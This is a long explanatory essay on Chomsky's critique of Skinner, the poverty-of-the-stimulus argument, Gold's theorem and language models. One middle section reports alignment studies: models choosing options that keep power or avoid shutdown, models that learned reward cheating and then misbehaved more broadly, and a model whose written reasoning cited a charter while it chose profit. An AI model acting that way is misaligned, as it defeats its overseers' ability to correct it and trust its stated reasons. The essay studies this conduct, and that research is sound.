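For human speech, Chomsky relied on everyday observation. A young child of immigrant parents may pick up fluent speech from other children in the street, while the parents miss its subtleties despite strong motivation and constant practice. Adults reading a newspaper understand countless sentences that don't resemble, in any simple physical sense, any they have met before. A behaviourist could attribute this to stimulus generalisation, in which a response learned to one stimulus spreads to similar ones. Chomsky thought this only gave the problem a new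 name, because nobody had said what makes the sentences similar. "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "marking papers can be a nuisance" look alike, but replacing "can be" with "are" makes the second ungrammatical and not the first.

These observations are strong evidence against the idea that adults must shape a child's speech by slow and careful reinforcement. They are weaker evidence about how children do learn, because Chomsky offered no measurements of what children hear or how fast they learn from it.

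### What the review did not claim

Readers often remember Chomsky's review as a proof that grammar is innate. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* notes that textbooks tend to present the debate as if Chomsky won. It quotes one that credits Skinner with the idea that children learn from "successive word associations". This idea is closer to how a language model is pretrained than to Skinner's theory, which was about the consequences of behavior.

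Chomsky suggested that human beings may be specially designed to construct grammars, since all normal children arrive remarkably quickly at comparable and very complex ones. He speculated that the brain might take in sentences of Chinese or English and produce the rules of that language. But he wrote that the child's capacity to generalise might be largely innate or might develop through learning or maturation. He concluded that there was "neither empirical evidence nor any known argument" for any specific claim about how much environment and organism each contribute to language learning. He and others later developed the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which was meant to supply such an argument. In a 1967 preface to a reprint, he wished that he had been less apologetic and hesitant about his alternative.

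The review does show how easily one can invent a history of training. A nestling thrush at first gapes for food when something jars the nest. Later it gapes at a moving object of a certain size, shape and position, and aims at the part that corresponds to the parent's head. The evidence was that this response matures without learning, yet one could easily write an account in which rewards gradually taught it to the nestling, and one could probably train rats to do something similar.

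### The behaviourists' answers

Skinner did not answer the review. In a lecture that accompanies the extended edition of *Verbal Behavior*, he recalled that he had received a 55-page typescript from someone he had never heard of, read half a dozen pages, seen that it missed the point of his book and stopped. The first full reply came from the psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale in 1970. According to *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Palmer, 2006), the journal *Language*, which had printed the review, rejected the reply, and MacCorquodale published it in a behaviour analysis journal that few linguists read.

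MacCorquodale agreed that Skinner's account of speech was an untested hypothesis, but pointed out that this doesn't make it false. He thought it extravagant to suppose that different laws apply inside and outside the laboratory, so one should assume that the laboratory principles hold elsewhere until they fail. He argued case by case that Skinner's terms were more objective than everyday ones. He denied that predicting behaviour requires knowledge of internal structure, since people routinely predict each other's behaviour without it. He also complained that Chomsky had ignored multiple causation, Skinner's repeated point that several variables act on an utterance at once. Chomsky replied in a 1973 footnote, which Palmer reprints in full. He wrote that he had been arguing that Skinner's claims are plainly false if taken literally and empty otherwise, and that he had not been trying to disprove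 them.

Palmer, a behaviour analyst, concedes that Chomsky raised a valid point, because terms from the animal laboratory might not extend to speech. But he thinks that Chomsky misread Skinner on purpose to score points. Skinner had written that scientists confirm a statement by generating further variables that increase its probability. Chomsky replied that, in that case, one could confirm a theory by pointing machine guns at a crowd and ordering people to shout the theory. Palmer answers that Skinner made confirmation depend on the kind of evidence, the reliability of the speakers and the listener's experience of both. Palmer also reports that when Chomsky wrote in a later review that Skinner surely did not mean that a "reinforcing" hobby makes the behaviour leading to it more probable, Skinner wrote in a private note that he meant precisely that.

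The note answers the charge that Skinner was only paraphrasing ordinary words, at least as to what he intended. But it commits him to a factual claim about every hobby, remark and poem that he called reinforced, and for most of them nobody had counted anything. Palmer compares Skinner's interpretations to the use of Newton's laws outside the laboratory, where they also look false if one forgets friction and wind. The comparison holds only when one can identify the disturbing causes separately, as a physicist can by measuring the wind around a falling leaf or dropping the leaf in a vacuum. Astronomers in 1846 also inferred a cause from its effect when they explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by an unseen planet. But their calculations showed where to look for the planet, and Neptune was there. Skinner's account of the painting gives no such way to check the cause he inferred.

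The law of effect is a tautology when stated generally, but it can still be used to make predictions. Once we have established that grain strengthens one response, we can predict that it will strengthen another. Herrnstein counted food deliveries and used them to predict how pigeons would divide their pecks. Garcia and Koelling's experiments with rats showed that such predictions have limits.

MacCorquodale was also right about multiple causation, but it doesn't help with the painting. If several unmeasured properties may each have contributed to "Dutch", the account becomes harder to refute. Wiest (1967), another early defender, held that such concepts need only be plausible in an interpretation, but the story of the thrush was plausible too.

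### "Because its data contained it"

Someone who explains a chatbot's behaviour by saying that its training data contained such behaviour can easily end up in Skinner's position, with an explanation that is available however the chatbot behaves. Pretraining text includes flattery and rudeness, caution and recklessness, and stories about robots that obey and robots that rebel. If the chatbot flatters its users, one can point to flattery in the data, and if it is blunt, one can point to plenty of blunt arguments.

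Some explanations by past training are nonetheless good. Three questions help distinguish them from the empty ones. Can we identify the relevant feature of the data without looking at the behaviour? Does adding or removing that feature change the behaviour? Can anyone predict the change before training the new model?

Researchers can often identify the relevant training data by counting phrases. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) searched collections of training text for phrases in which a speaker calls itself an AI. The Pile, a public collection of 383 billion tokens, contains no instances of "as an AI language model". The phrase is almost as rare in Dolma, another public collection, but thousands of times more frequent in the examples that developers use for fine-tuning. In ordinary English, "I don't have time" is about a hundred times as common as "I don't have feelings", so pretraining text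 would do little to make a model deny having feelings in particular. These counts, which anyone can make before running a model, make it likely that chatbots get this way of talking from fine-tuning, though only training a model without those examples would show that it depends on them.

Counting is harder when the feature is a theme, because themes come mixed together. *Social Priors* (2026) studies how descriptions of the people who use AI affect whether a model trusts and cooperates. Its antisocial documents also described the AI's own role and conduct, and those descriptions might have caused the effect instead. The researchers therefore generated a new set, designed to omit the descriptions of the AI but keep the people's harmful intentions. They warn that more than one thing still changes in this comparison, because newer software produced the text and some of the new documents link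 AI output to workplace aggression or attacks on someone's reputation.

### Taking text about AI out, and putting it in

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how removing training data affects a model's conduct. The researchers tested whether models behave badly as AI assistants partly because so much writing portrays AI behaving badly, a possibility known as self-fulfilling misalignment. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to find documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining text, and replaced them with other documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs taking harmful actions in one version and acting well in the other.

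Tice and colleagues then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would serve an AI that wanted to keep its power or avoid being shut down. They wrote one set of questions from articles and based the synthetic documents on those questions. They wrote another set from textbooks and kept it out of the documents. The figures are the percentage of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

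| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text about AI changed the model's behaviour, so that text explains part of its behaviour. It can't explain the 31% of article scenarios in which the model trained without it still chose the misaligned option. The filter also removed general discussion of AI along with stories about evil machines, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions, while the effect of adding bad examples was small and did not carry over. Choosing at random between two options gives about 50%, so a score of 51% is consistent with no tendency either way.

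Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, so the researchers could not repeat runs with different random seeds. Their error bars measure variation across eight ways of laying out the questions, not differences between runs. They also had no version with a random 9% of the text replaced. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared its filter with a random control and averaged over three seeds, but it measured benchmark scores, not conduct. The drop from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be chance, especially as adding the good examples only late in training also worked. The 14-point drop from filtering is less certain.

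Both models then went through the same fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, most of the safety examples in the fine-tuning were about dangerous requests and toxic language, not deception or the pursuit of power, so little in this stage contradicted what the models had learned earlier.

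In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model picks which of five ships to send on a trading run, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They trained one copy of a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who seek profit. They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the charter and profit later favoured different ships, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the most profitable ship 92% of the time. So the documents settled which motive each copy learned from fine-tuning examples that fitted both.

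Then Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter models trained with and without the 164 examples described and endorsed the charter about equally. An outsider who found the charter documents in the training data and talked to both models would probably explain the conduct of both by the charter, and would be wrong about the one trained with the 164 examples. A similar model trained by reward sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning and then chose profit.

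So the presence of a behaviour in the data isn't enough to produce it, and isn't always enough to keep it. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes a very small model, with 11.5 million weights, that learned a rule about pronouns during pretraining. When the researchers changed how often certain pronouns occurred in the training text, the model lost the rule, although they had not deleted any examples of it. Someone searching the text afterwards would still find all the evidence for the rule but wouldn't know why the model did not follow it. The study used synthetic text and tested one grammatical rule, and nobody has shown the same for conduct.

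The best interventions therefore target the proposed cause. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Models that had learned to cheat for reward in training began to misbehave in other ways as well. One explanation is that pretraining had linked such cheating with bad behaviour in general. The researchers trained a model on documents that broke this link, and the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Showing only that the pretraining text contained villains would have been much weaker evidence for this explanation.

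### Tracing an output back to its examples

Another approach starts with something a trained model did and works out which training examples contributed to it. For each example, the question is how the output would have differed without it. Retraining the model once per example would take far too long, so researchers estimate the answer with calculus. Suppose that training has found weights that minimise the average error over n examples. If one removes an example z, the weights shift by roughly

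change in weights ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · (slope of the error on z)

The slope is how much the error on z changes as each weight moves. H, called the Hessian, measures how sharply the average error curves as the weights change. Multiplying the shift in the weights by the slope of a particular output gives an estimate of the effect on that output. This method is called influence functions.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, trained to be as close as possible to ten numbers, and the error on each number is half the squared distance. The best weight is the average of the ten numbers, which is 5. One of them is 15. The slope of the error on it is 5 − 15 = −10, and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing it will shift the weight by −10/10 = −1, to 4. The true average of the remaining nine is 35/9, or about 3.9. The prediction is slightly off because the formula treats the removal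 as a tiny change.

For a language model, H would have billions of rows and columns, and training usually stops before the error reaches its minimum. Practical methods therefore rely on rough approximations. Ilyas and Engstrom avoided the problem by calculating how each example affects the final weights through the whole of training. Tice and colleagues mention work by Grosse (2023), Pan (2025) and Jaburi (2025) that traces misaligned behaviour to particular training examples, and suggest that their own models would suit this kind of work.

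Tracing resembles Skinner's treatment of the painting in that the investigator starts from the response and looks for its cause. But an influence score is a prediction about a model trained without the example, and retraining can prove it wrong. Until someone retrains the model, a list of the most influential documents is a set of hypotheses. Documents with low individual scores can also have a large effect together. If a model has learned the same thing from a thousand stories about rebellious robots, removing any one of them will change almost nothing.

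### Forecasts made before training

A forecast also needs a measurement that nobody can adjust afterwards. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that in a well-known study of surprising fine-tuning results, a model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight questions the researchers picked afterwards as interesting, but only 6% of the time on the 48 they had fixed in advance.

Ilyas and Engstrom made real forecasts, but they predicted the size of an error rather than a model's conduct. Developers add documents on good behaviour to the training data in the hope that a model will apply the principles in situations that nobody has demonstrated. Baines and colleagues tested this with a charter of seven clauses. The documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The models learned those five fully, with or without the documents. On the other two,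 the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed models obeying those two clauses with general descriptions of obedience.

Tice and colleagues tested a forecast that others had already made, that writing about AI could be self-fulfilling. The forecast was right about the direction of the effect for the good examples, even on questions that the documents did not cover. It was wrong about the bad examples, which made no difference on the textbook questions. It was also wrong after fine-tuning, when the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for fine-tuning to correct. That may well be true, and other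 work also suggests it. But then the same documents could explain either more misalignment or less, and at present researchers have to train the model to find out which.

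## What does the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument prove?

In 1959 Chomsky knew of no argument for any specific claim about how much of language the child contributes. He offered one in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), which treats the child as a device that takes in a sample of speech and produces a grammar, the system of rules behind the language. The sample is small and full of slips and false starts, he argued, yet children in one community arrive at much the same grammar whatever their intelligence or motivation. He concluded that the device must have a good deal of structure before it receives any speech.

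The name came later. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, trace "argument from poverty of the stimulus" to Chomsky's *Rules and Representations* (1980), where he called it a variant of a classical argument in the theory of knowledge. Other writers took up the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. Pullum and Scholz count thirteen different claims that appear under it, for example that children learn fast, that nobody rewards them for learning, and that they never hear most of the sentences they could understand. They chose to examine the version they thought strongest:

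1. Children learn their first language either from data alone, using the general methods by which they learn other things, or with the help of inborn knowledge about language.
2. A child who learns from data alone cannot learn anything for which the crucial evidence is missing.
3. Children do learn things for which the crucial evidence is missing.
4. So children do not learn their first language from data alone.
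5. Therefore inborn knowledge about language helps them.

The argument is valid, so only its premises are open to dispute. Premise 2 is true by definition, and Pullum and Scholz accept premise 1 for the sake of argument, although they say that it may be false. They criticize premise 3, a factual claim about what children know and what they hear. To illustrate what would support it, they use the phrase "by and large", which no other English phrase resembles. If someone who had never heard the phrase knew that "By and large, things are fine" is good English, they would have knowledge without evidence.

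The linguist Geoffrey Sampson thought the argument refutes itself. Suppose a linguist claims that speakers know some fact about English for which there is no evidence. If she learned the fact from English sentences, there is evidence after all, and a child could use it too. If she relies on her own inborn knowledge, she has assumed what she wanted to prove. Pullum and Scholz answer that the evidence may exist but be too rare for a child to hear. A linguist can still find it by searching millions of sentences.

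### Two rules for asking a question

The standard example is the English yes/no question. Speakers form one by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "is", "can" or "will", to the front of a statement. If the statement has two auxiliaries, the child has to know which one to move. The sentences below are Chomsky's, from 1971.

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main clause's auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
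| The dog in the corner is hungry. | Is the dog in the corner hungry? | Is the dog in the corner hungry? |
| The dog that is in the corner is hungry. | Is the dog that in the corner is hungry? (wrong) | Is the dog that is in the corner hungry? |

Both rules work for simple statements, which make up nearly all of what a young child hears. They differ only when another auxiliary comes before the main clause's auxiliary. The first-auxiliary rule looks simpler because a learner can apply it by going through the words in order. To apply the correct rule, the learner has to group the words into phrases and recognise that "the dog that is in the corner" is a single unit. Linguists call such a rule structure-dependent.

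Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama (1987) tested whether children move the right auxiliary. They told children aged between three years two months and five years eleven months to "ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". None of the children moved the wrong auxiliary, though some made other mistakes, such as "Is the man who is hungry is ordering dinner?" Ambridge and colleagues (2008) later got a few six- and seven-year-olds to move the wrong one by using auxiliaries other than "is". But most children follow the structure-dependent rule most of the time, and Chomsky claimed that a person might live a whole life without hearing a sentence that decides between the two rules.

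### Sixteen settings and 65,536 rules

The argument has a weak conclusion and a strong one. The weak conclusion is that the learner must have some inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. A counting argument is enough to prove this. The strong conclusion is that this bias must be innate and specific to language.

Imagine a box with four switches, each up or down, and a lamp that lights for only some settings of the switches. There are 2⁴ = 16 settings. A complete rule specifies whether the lamp lights for each setting, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Suppose a learner has seen ten of the settings and whether the lamp lit for each. The learner hasn't seen the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit everything it has seen.

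For each of the six unseen settings, every one of the 64 rules has a partner that gives the opposite answer for that setting and the same answer for all the others. The partner fits the ten observations just as well, so the lamp lights in that setting under 32 of the rules and stays dark under the other 32. Even after fifteen observations, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the sixteenth setting. A learner that treats all the rules that fit as equally good can only guess about a setting it hasn't seen.

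The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this point about learning programs in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). He defined a bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, other than consistency with the examples. He argued that a program without a bias can only look up the cases it has already seen.

If the learner assumes that at most one switch matters, only ten rules are possible: always on, always off, and for each of the four switches "on when up" or "on when down". Any two of these rules disagree on at least eight settings, and only six settings are unseen, so at most one rule can fit all ten observations. If one does, the learner can use it to answer for all six. Those answers will be right if at most one switch does matter; otherwise, the learner will end up with a wrong rule or with none.

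The result applies to neural networks because a network gives some output for every input, including inputs that were not in its training data. A network with enough units can represent all 65,536 rules. If training brings its error on the ten examples to zero, the network will compute one of the 64 rules that fit them, although the data and the error measure do not distinguish between those rules. Something else must determine which one, such as the network's design, the training procedure or the starting weights. Developers can also add a bias to the objective, such as a penalty for large weights. The same applies to a language model on a much larger scale, since almost every conversation it has with a user is an input that was not in its training data.

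So training data alone can't explain how a model behaves in new circumstances. Models trained on the same data may still behave alike there, because networks of many designs may share a bias that leads them all to learn the same rule. Whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

### From some bias to an innate and linguistic one

The learner with the lamp needed a bias, the assumption that at most one switch matters. That assumption has nothing to do with language, and the example doesn't show where it came from. A person might have learned from other boxes that usually only one switch is connected.

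*The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier, 2011) distinguishes what a child knows about questions in particular from the more abstract knowledge that sentences consist of phrases inside phrases, which makes the right rule for questions easier to find. The weak conclusion of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is that the child has some such abstract knowledge. Showing that this knowledge is innate requires the further premise that the child could not have learned it, or could not have learned it early enough. Even if it is innate, it may not be specific to language. A general preference for simple descriptions, or a limit on memory, might be inborn and affect everything a person learns.

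Not everyone who uses the argument draws the strong conclusion. Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, ask only whether a linguistically neutral learner would be justified in reaching the same conclusions as people from the same input. They explicitly leave open whether the missing knowledge is specific to language. The source of a neural network's abilities can be similarly ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* notes that engineers who write no grammar into a network may still have given it a helpful bias, because they developed designs such as the transformer, now the usual one for language models, to handle dependencies between distant words.

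The strong conclusion may well be true in some cases. The experiments on taste and illness in rats showed that animals can have specialised, inborn biases, and the evidence is good because the experimenters controlled what the animals were exposed to. Lan and colleagues note that nobody can control children's language input like this, which is why so much of the dispute has been about counting sentences.

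### How poor is the input?

Pullum and Scholz looked for sentences that would show a child which auxiliary to move, and found some in every collection of text they tried. The fifteenth question they read in the *Wall Street Journal* was the first example, "How fundamental are the changes these events portend?" A rule that moves the first auxiliary would instead have produced "How fundamental do the changes these events portend are?" They also found "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?" Sampson had already pointed to a line in William Blake's "The Tyger", "Did he who made the lamb make thee?"

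Financial journalism differs from the speech young children hear, so Pullum and Scholz also searched recordings of adults talking to a girl called Nina. In a single session, when she was just over two, they found three questions of the deciding kind, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" They then estimated how many such questions a child hears by the age of three. They started with the lowest figure in Hart and Risley's study of American families, 10 million words for children in households on welfare. At four words an utterance, that is 2.5 million utterances. About 30% of what parents said to children were questions, which makes 750,000. If 1% of those are of the deciding kind, the child has heard 7,500. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the child would have heard 750, and Pullum and Scholz asked the argument's defenders to say why that would not be enough.

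Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied that the session with three examples had more of them than any other in the Nina collection. In all 56 files, they found fourteen deciding examples among 46,499 adult sentences, 20,651 of which were questions. All fourteen began with a word like "where" or "what", and none was a yes/no question of the kind Chomsky had described. The recordings of a boy called Adam had four examples in 20,372 sentences, and again none was a yes/no question. Legate and Yang doubt that five of these eighteen should count, because a child could understand "What's that you're drawing?" without moving anything.

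They also proposed a way to judge how many examples are enough. If children master two choices at about the same age, they argued, the evidence for each should be about equally frequent. English-speaking children stop leaving out the subject of a sentence at around three. The evidence that English requires a subject is thought to be sentences such as "There is a dog", where "there" fills the place without meaning anything. Legate and Yang found that these made up about 1.2% of a sample of adult speech. The evidence that German and Dutch put the verb second is about as common, and children learn that at about the same age. The deciding questions make up 0.03% of the sentences in the Nina recordings, forty times less. (Legate and Yang also give the figure 0.068%, which later writers have quoted as a share of all sentences. It is a share of the questions only.)

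The two sides disagree less about the numbers than their tone suggests. At the rate in the Nina recordings, a child who hears 2.5 million utterances will meet about 750 deciding questions, the lower figure that Pullum and Scholz were prepared to accept. At Adam's rate, the child would meet about 490. On the same assumptions, the child would hear about 30,000 sentences of the "There is" kind. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of direct evidence at 0.22% in a corpus that includes film subtitles and simple written texts as well as speech to children.

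I don't think counting examples can settle whether 750 are enough. Legate and Yang's comparison assumes that a child learns each rule separately, from direct examples of it. A learner that already expects sentences to have phrases inside phrases would need far fewer examples than one that starts by counting words, and the dispute is about how it came to expect this. Lan and colleagues add that counts can mislead in both directions, because a learner may pick up the rule from sentences nobody thought to count, or may ignore a few rare examples as noise.

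Legate and Yang also complain that their opponents consider only one wrong rule. The simple questions children hear would also fit "move the last auxiliary" or "move the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number". As in the lamp example, many rules fit the data, but here there are infinitely many instead of 64. This is a good reason to accept the weak conclusion but a poor reason to accept the strong one, since a child needs no special knowledge of language to ignore rules about prime numbers.

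### A general learner that prefers hierarchy

Perfors and colleagues asked whether a learner could discover from ordinary speech that sentences have phrases inside phrases. Their learner compares whole grammars using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

probability of T and G, given D ∝ P(D | G) × P(G | T) × P(T)

Here D is the speech the learner has heard, G is a particular grammar and T is that grammar's type, either hierarchical or linear. (The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".) P(D | G) is high if the grammar makes the observed sentences likely. P(G | T) is high if the grammar is simple. P(T) is the learner's initial preference for a type. The researchers made it equal for all types, so the learner had no bias towards hierarchy.

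The preference for hierarchy comes from the trade-off between simplicity and fit. Suppose noun phrases come in ten patterns, such as "the dog" or "the dog in the corner". A list of all sentences with a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase then needs 10 × 10 = 100 entries. A hierarchical grammar needs only eleven rules, ten for the noun phrase patterns and one for combining a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase into a sentence. A linear grammar can be shorter than the list, but it has to repeat the patterns wherever a noun phrase can occur.

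The researchers took the adult speech in the Adam recordings and replaced each word with its part of speech. They compared hierarchical grammars with three kinds of linear grammar: a list of the sentence patterns, a very simple grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other, and grammars of intermediate complexity that build sentences strictly in one direction. The hierarchical grammars were the most probable, and as little as a few hours of conversation could be enough to show this. The best hierarchical grammar also produced the correct form of questions like "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" although the data contained only indirect evidence for it. Once a learner has found from statements that "the dog that is in the corner" can stand wherever "the dog" can, it can use the longer phrase in a question too.

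This undermines premise 1, because a learner can combine general methods with the ability to represent many kinds of structure, rather than relying on either innate knowledge of language or crude generalisation from examples. It also weakens the case for premise 3, since the crucial evidence for a rule about questions may be in sentences that are not questions, which children hear often.

The result has several limits. Perfors and colleagues gave their learner the ability to represent hierarchical grammars and tested only whether it would select one. They defend this by noting that people also use hierarchies for family trees and plans, so the ability need not be specific to language. They designed the main grammars by hand, improved them with a limited computer search, and did not show how a child could find the best one among so many. They also gave the learner the parts of speech and removed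 the most complicated sentences. Their grammars do not derive questions from statements, whereas Chomsky's rule about moving an auxiliary does. Robert Berwick and Chomsky objected that work of this kind misses the original point of the argument. Perfors and colleagues claim only that a learner could in principle acquire the knowledge this way. That answers the claim that no general learner could, but it doesn't show how children do it.

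### Gold's theorem

Even if children heard plenty of correct questions, a problem would remain, which Pullum and Scholz credit to Robert Freidin. "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" shows that a speaker may move the main clause's auxiliary, but not that moving the one in the relative clause is forbidden. A child who thought either could be moved would hear nothing to contradict this unless somebody corrected the child's own mistakes, which most researchers think parents seldom do consistently.

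E. Mark Gold studied the general problem in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). In his model, a language is a set of sentences. An opponent chooses one language from a known collection and presents its sentences one by one. The opponent can use any order and repeat sentences, but every sentence must eventually appear. After each sentence, the learner names a language. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right one. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every language in a collection that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

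A simple example shows why. Suppose the only word is "ha". Language 1 contains just "ha", language 2 contains "ha" and "ha ha", and so on, and the infinite language contains every string of "ha"s. The opponent begins by repeating "ha". The learner must eventually name language 1, or it would fail if that were the true language. The opponent then adds "ha ha" and repeats the two sentences until the learner names language 2, then adds "ha ha ha", and so on for ever. Every string of "ha"s eventually appears, so the opponent has presented the infinite language fairly, yet the learner never stops changing its answer.

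The standard mathematical families of grammars, including the hierarchical ones that Perfors and colleagues used, can each describe every finite language and many infinite ones. Gold's result therefore applies to all of them, and people have often cited it as a proof that children must have innate grammar. Pullum and Scholz think this grossly overstates the theorem. It does show a version of the weak conclusion, that a learner with no corrections, facing this opponent, must start with some restriction on which languages are possible. It doesn't show what the restriction is or whether it applies only to language. Gold himself suggested that children might get corrections in some unrecognised form, or that the order in which they hear sentences might not be arbitrary.

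The theorem also assumes an opponent who may arrange sentences to mislead the learner. Real speakers don't do this to children, so a child can learn something from what they never say. If English speakers chose at random which auxiliary to move, the chance that twenty of these questions would all have the main clause's auxiliary in front would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A child who had heard twenty such questions would have good reason to think that the other form is not allowed. More generally, James Horning showed in 1969 that learning is possible for probabilistic grammars, which give each sentence a certain chance of occurring. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) report that, for a wide class of languages, a learner can use samples alone to recover the exact process that generates the sentences. These results depend on assumptions about how the samples arise, and in practice the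 learner might need more data or computing time than any child has.

### Producing a language without identifying it

Gold's learner has to name the right language, but a speaker might not need to. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan kept Gold's opponent and changed the task. The learner now has to produce sentences it has not yet seen, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every sentence it produces belongs to the true language. Every language in the collection must be infinite, because otherwise the learner could run out of new sentences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one learner can then succeed for any collection whose languages can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one, including collections for which Gold's task is impossible.

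For example, we can add every string of "ho"s to each of the "ha" languages. All the languages are now infinite, and Gold's opponent can still keep the learner changing its guess about how many "ha"s are allowed. But a learner that only has to produce new sentences can ignore that question and say "ho", "ho ho", "ho ho ho" and so on, skipping any string it has already heard, because these sentences are correct in every one of the languages.

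Most collections have no such obviously safe part, so the general method looks for one. The learner goes down the list and keeps the languages that contain everything it has heard. From these it picks a chain in which each language lies inside the ones before it, and it generates from the last language in the chain that it has reached. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that the true language eventually joins the chain and stays in it. After that, the learner always generates from the true language or a part of it, although it may never know which.

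The theorem shows that a learner can produce correct sentences without knowing which language it is producing, so fluent output from a person or a network doesn't prove that the speaker has worked out the grammar. The theorem doesn't show that language models use anything like this method, and for an infinite list of candidate languages it sets no general limit on how long the learner may take. The list and its order also give the learner a built-in bias, though a far weaker one than Chomsky had in mind, since the list could contain every language that a computer can generate.

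The learner can also succeed while using very little of the language. The learner in the example never says "ha", and a learner of English could meet the standard without ever asking a question about a dog that is in the corner. Children can't avoid such questions in an experiment like Crain and Nakayama's, where the adult chooses what the child must ask about and the child has to find the right form. Chomsky's argument concerns what speakers know about such sentences, including that some of them are wrong, and a guarantee about producing correct ones does not explain how speakers acquire that knowledge.

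## Have language models refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument?

Language models look like the general learner that defenders of innate grammar thought impossible. Developers write no grammar rules into them, yet after training on enough text the models produce English with hardly any grammatical mistakes. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi concluded that such models undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". His critics reply that a network that has read more than a person could hear in a hundred lifetimes is weak evidence about what a three-year-old can learn. Since then, researchers have trained networks on roughly as much language as a child gets and tested them on the sentences the argument is about.

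### Piantadosi's case

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition had said that a learner needs inborn principles, for example about whom "herself" can refer to, or which parts of a sentence a question can ask about. Piantadosi points out that nobody built these principles into language models, which learn only by predicting the next word. In early 2023 he asked ChatGPT to explain how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier, and it wrote a coherent, grammatical story. He also asked it for ten sentences like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. It produced "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly", though some of the other sentences were not meaningless. A version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 scored nearly 90% on SyntaxGym, a collection of tests of grammatical constructions.

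He also treats a trained model as a theory of language. Suppose that a physicist doesn't know whether a force weakens in proportion to distance or to the square of distance. She can cover both possibilities with one equation:

force = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

If the force at distance 2 is a quarter of the force at distance 1, then α must be 0, and the inverse-square theory is right. Fitting one number has decided between two theories, and according to Piantadosi, training a network does the same with billions of numbers and a vast range of possible theories. The physicist knows what α = 0 means, whereas nobody can read a grammar off billions of weights. Piantadosi accepts this, but thinks the weights contain the theory and leaves finding it to further research.

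Chomsky objects that with such models "anything goes". He argues that a system that can learn every pattern, including patterns no human language has, explains nothing about human language. Piantadosi answers that no learner is like this in practice. A simple three-layer network can in principle approximate any computable function, but it predicts text badly, while networks with an attention mechanism, which lets a prediction depend on words far back in the text, predict it well. This is a good answer, but it concedes that a learner's design matters. If the models succeed because their design suits the task, they threaten only the strong conclusion of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, that the learner's bias must be innate and specific to language.

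### More data than a child, and a jet that isn't a bird

Piantadosi acknowledged the biggest weakness in his case, which is that current models train on at least a few thousand times as much language as a child hears. He expected small changes in design to let models learn from far less, and cited work suggesting that 10 to 100 million words are enough to learn most grammar.

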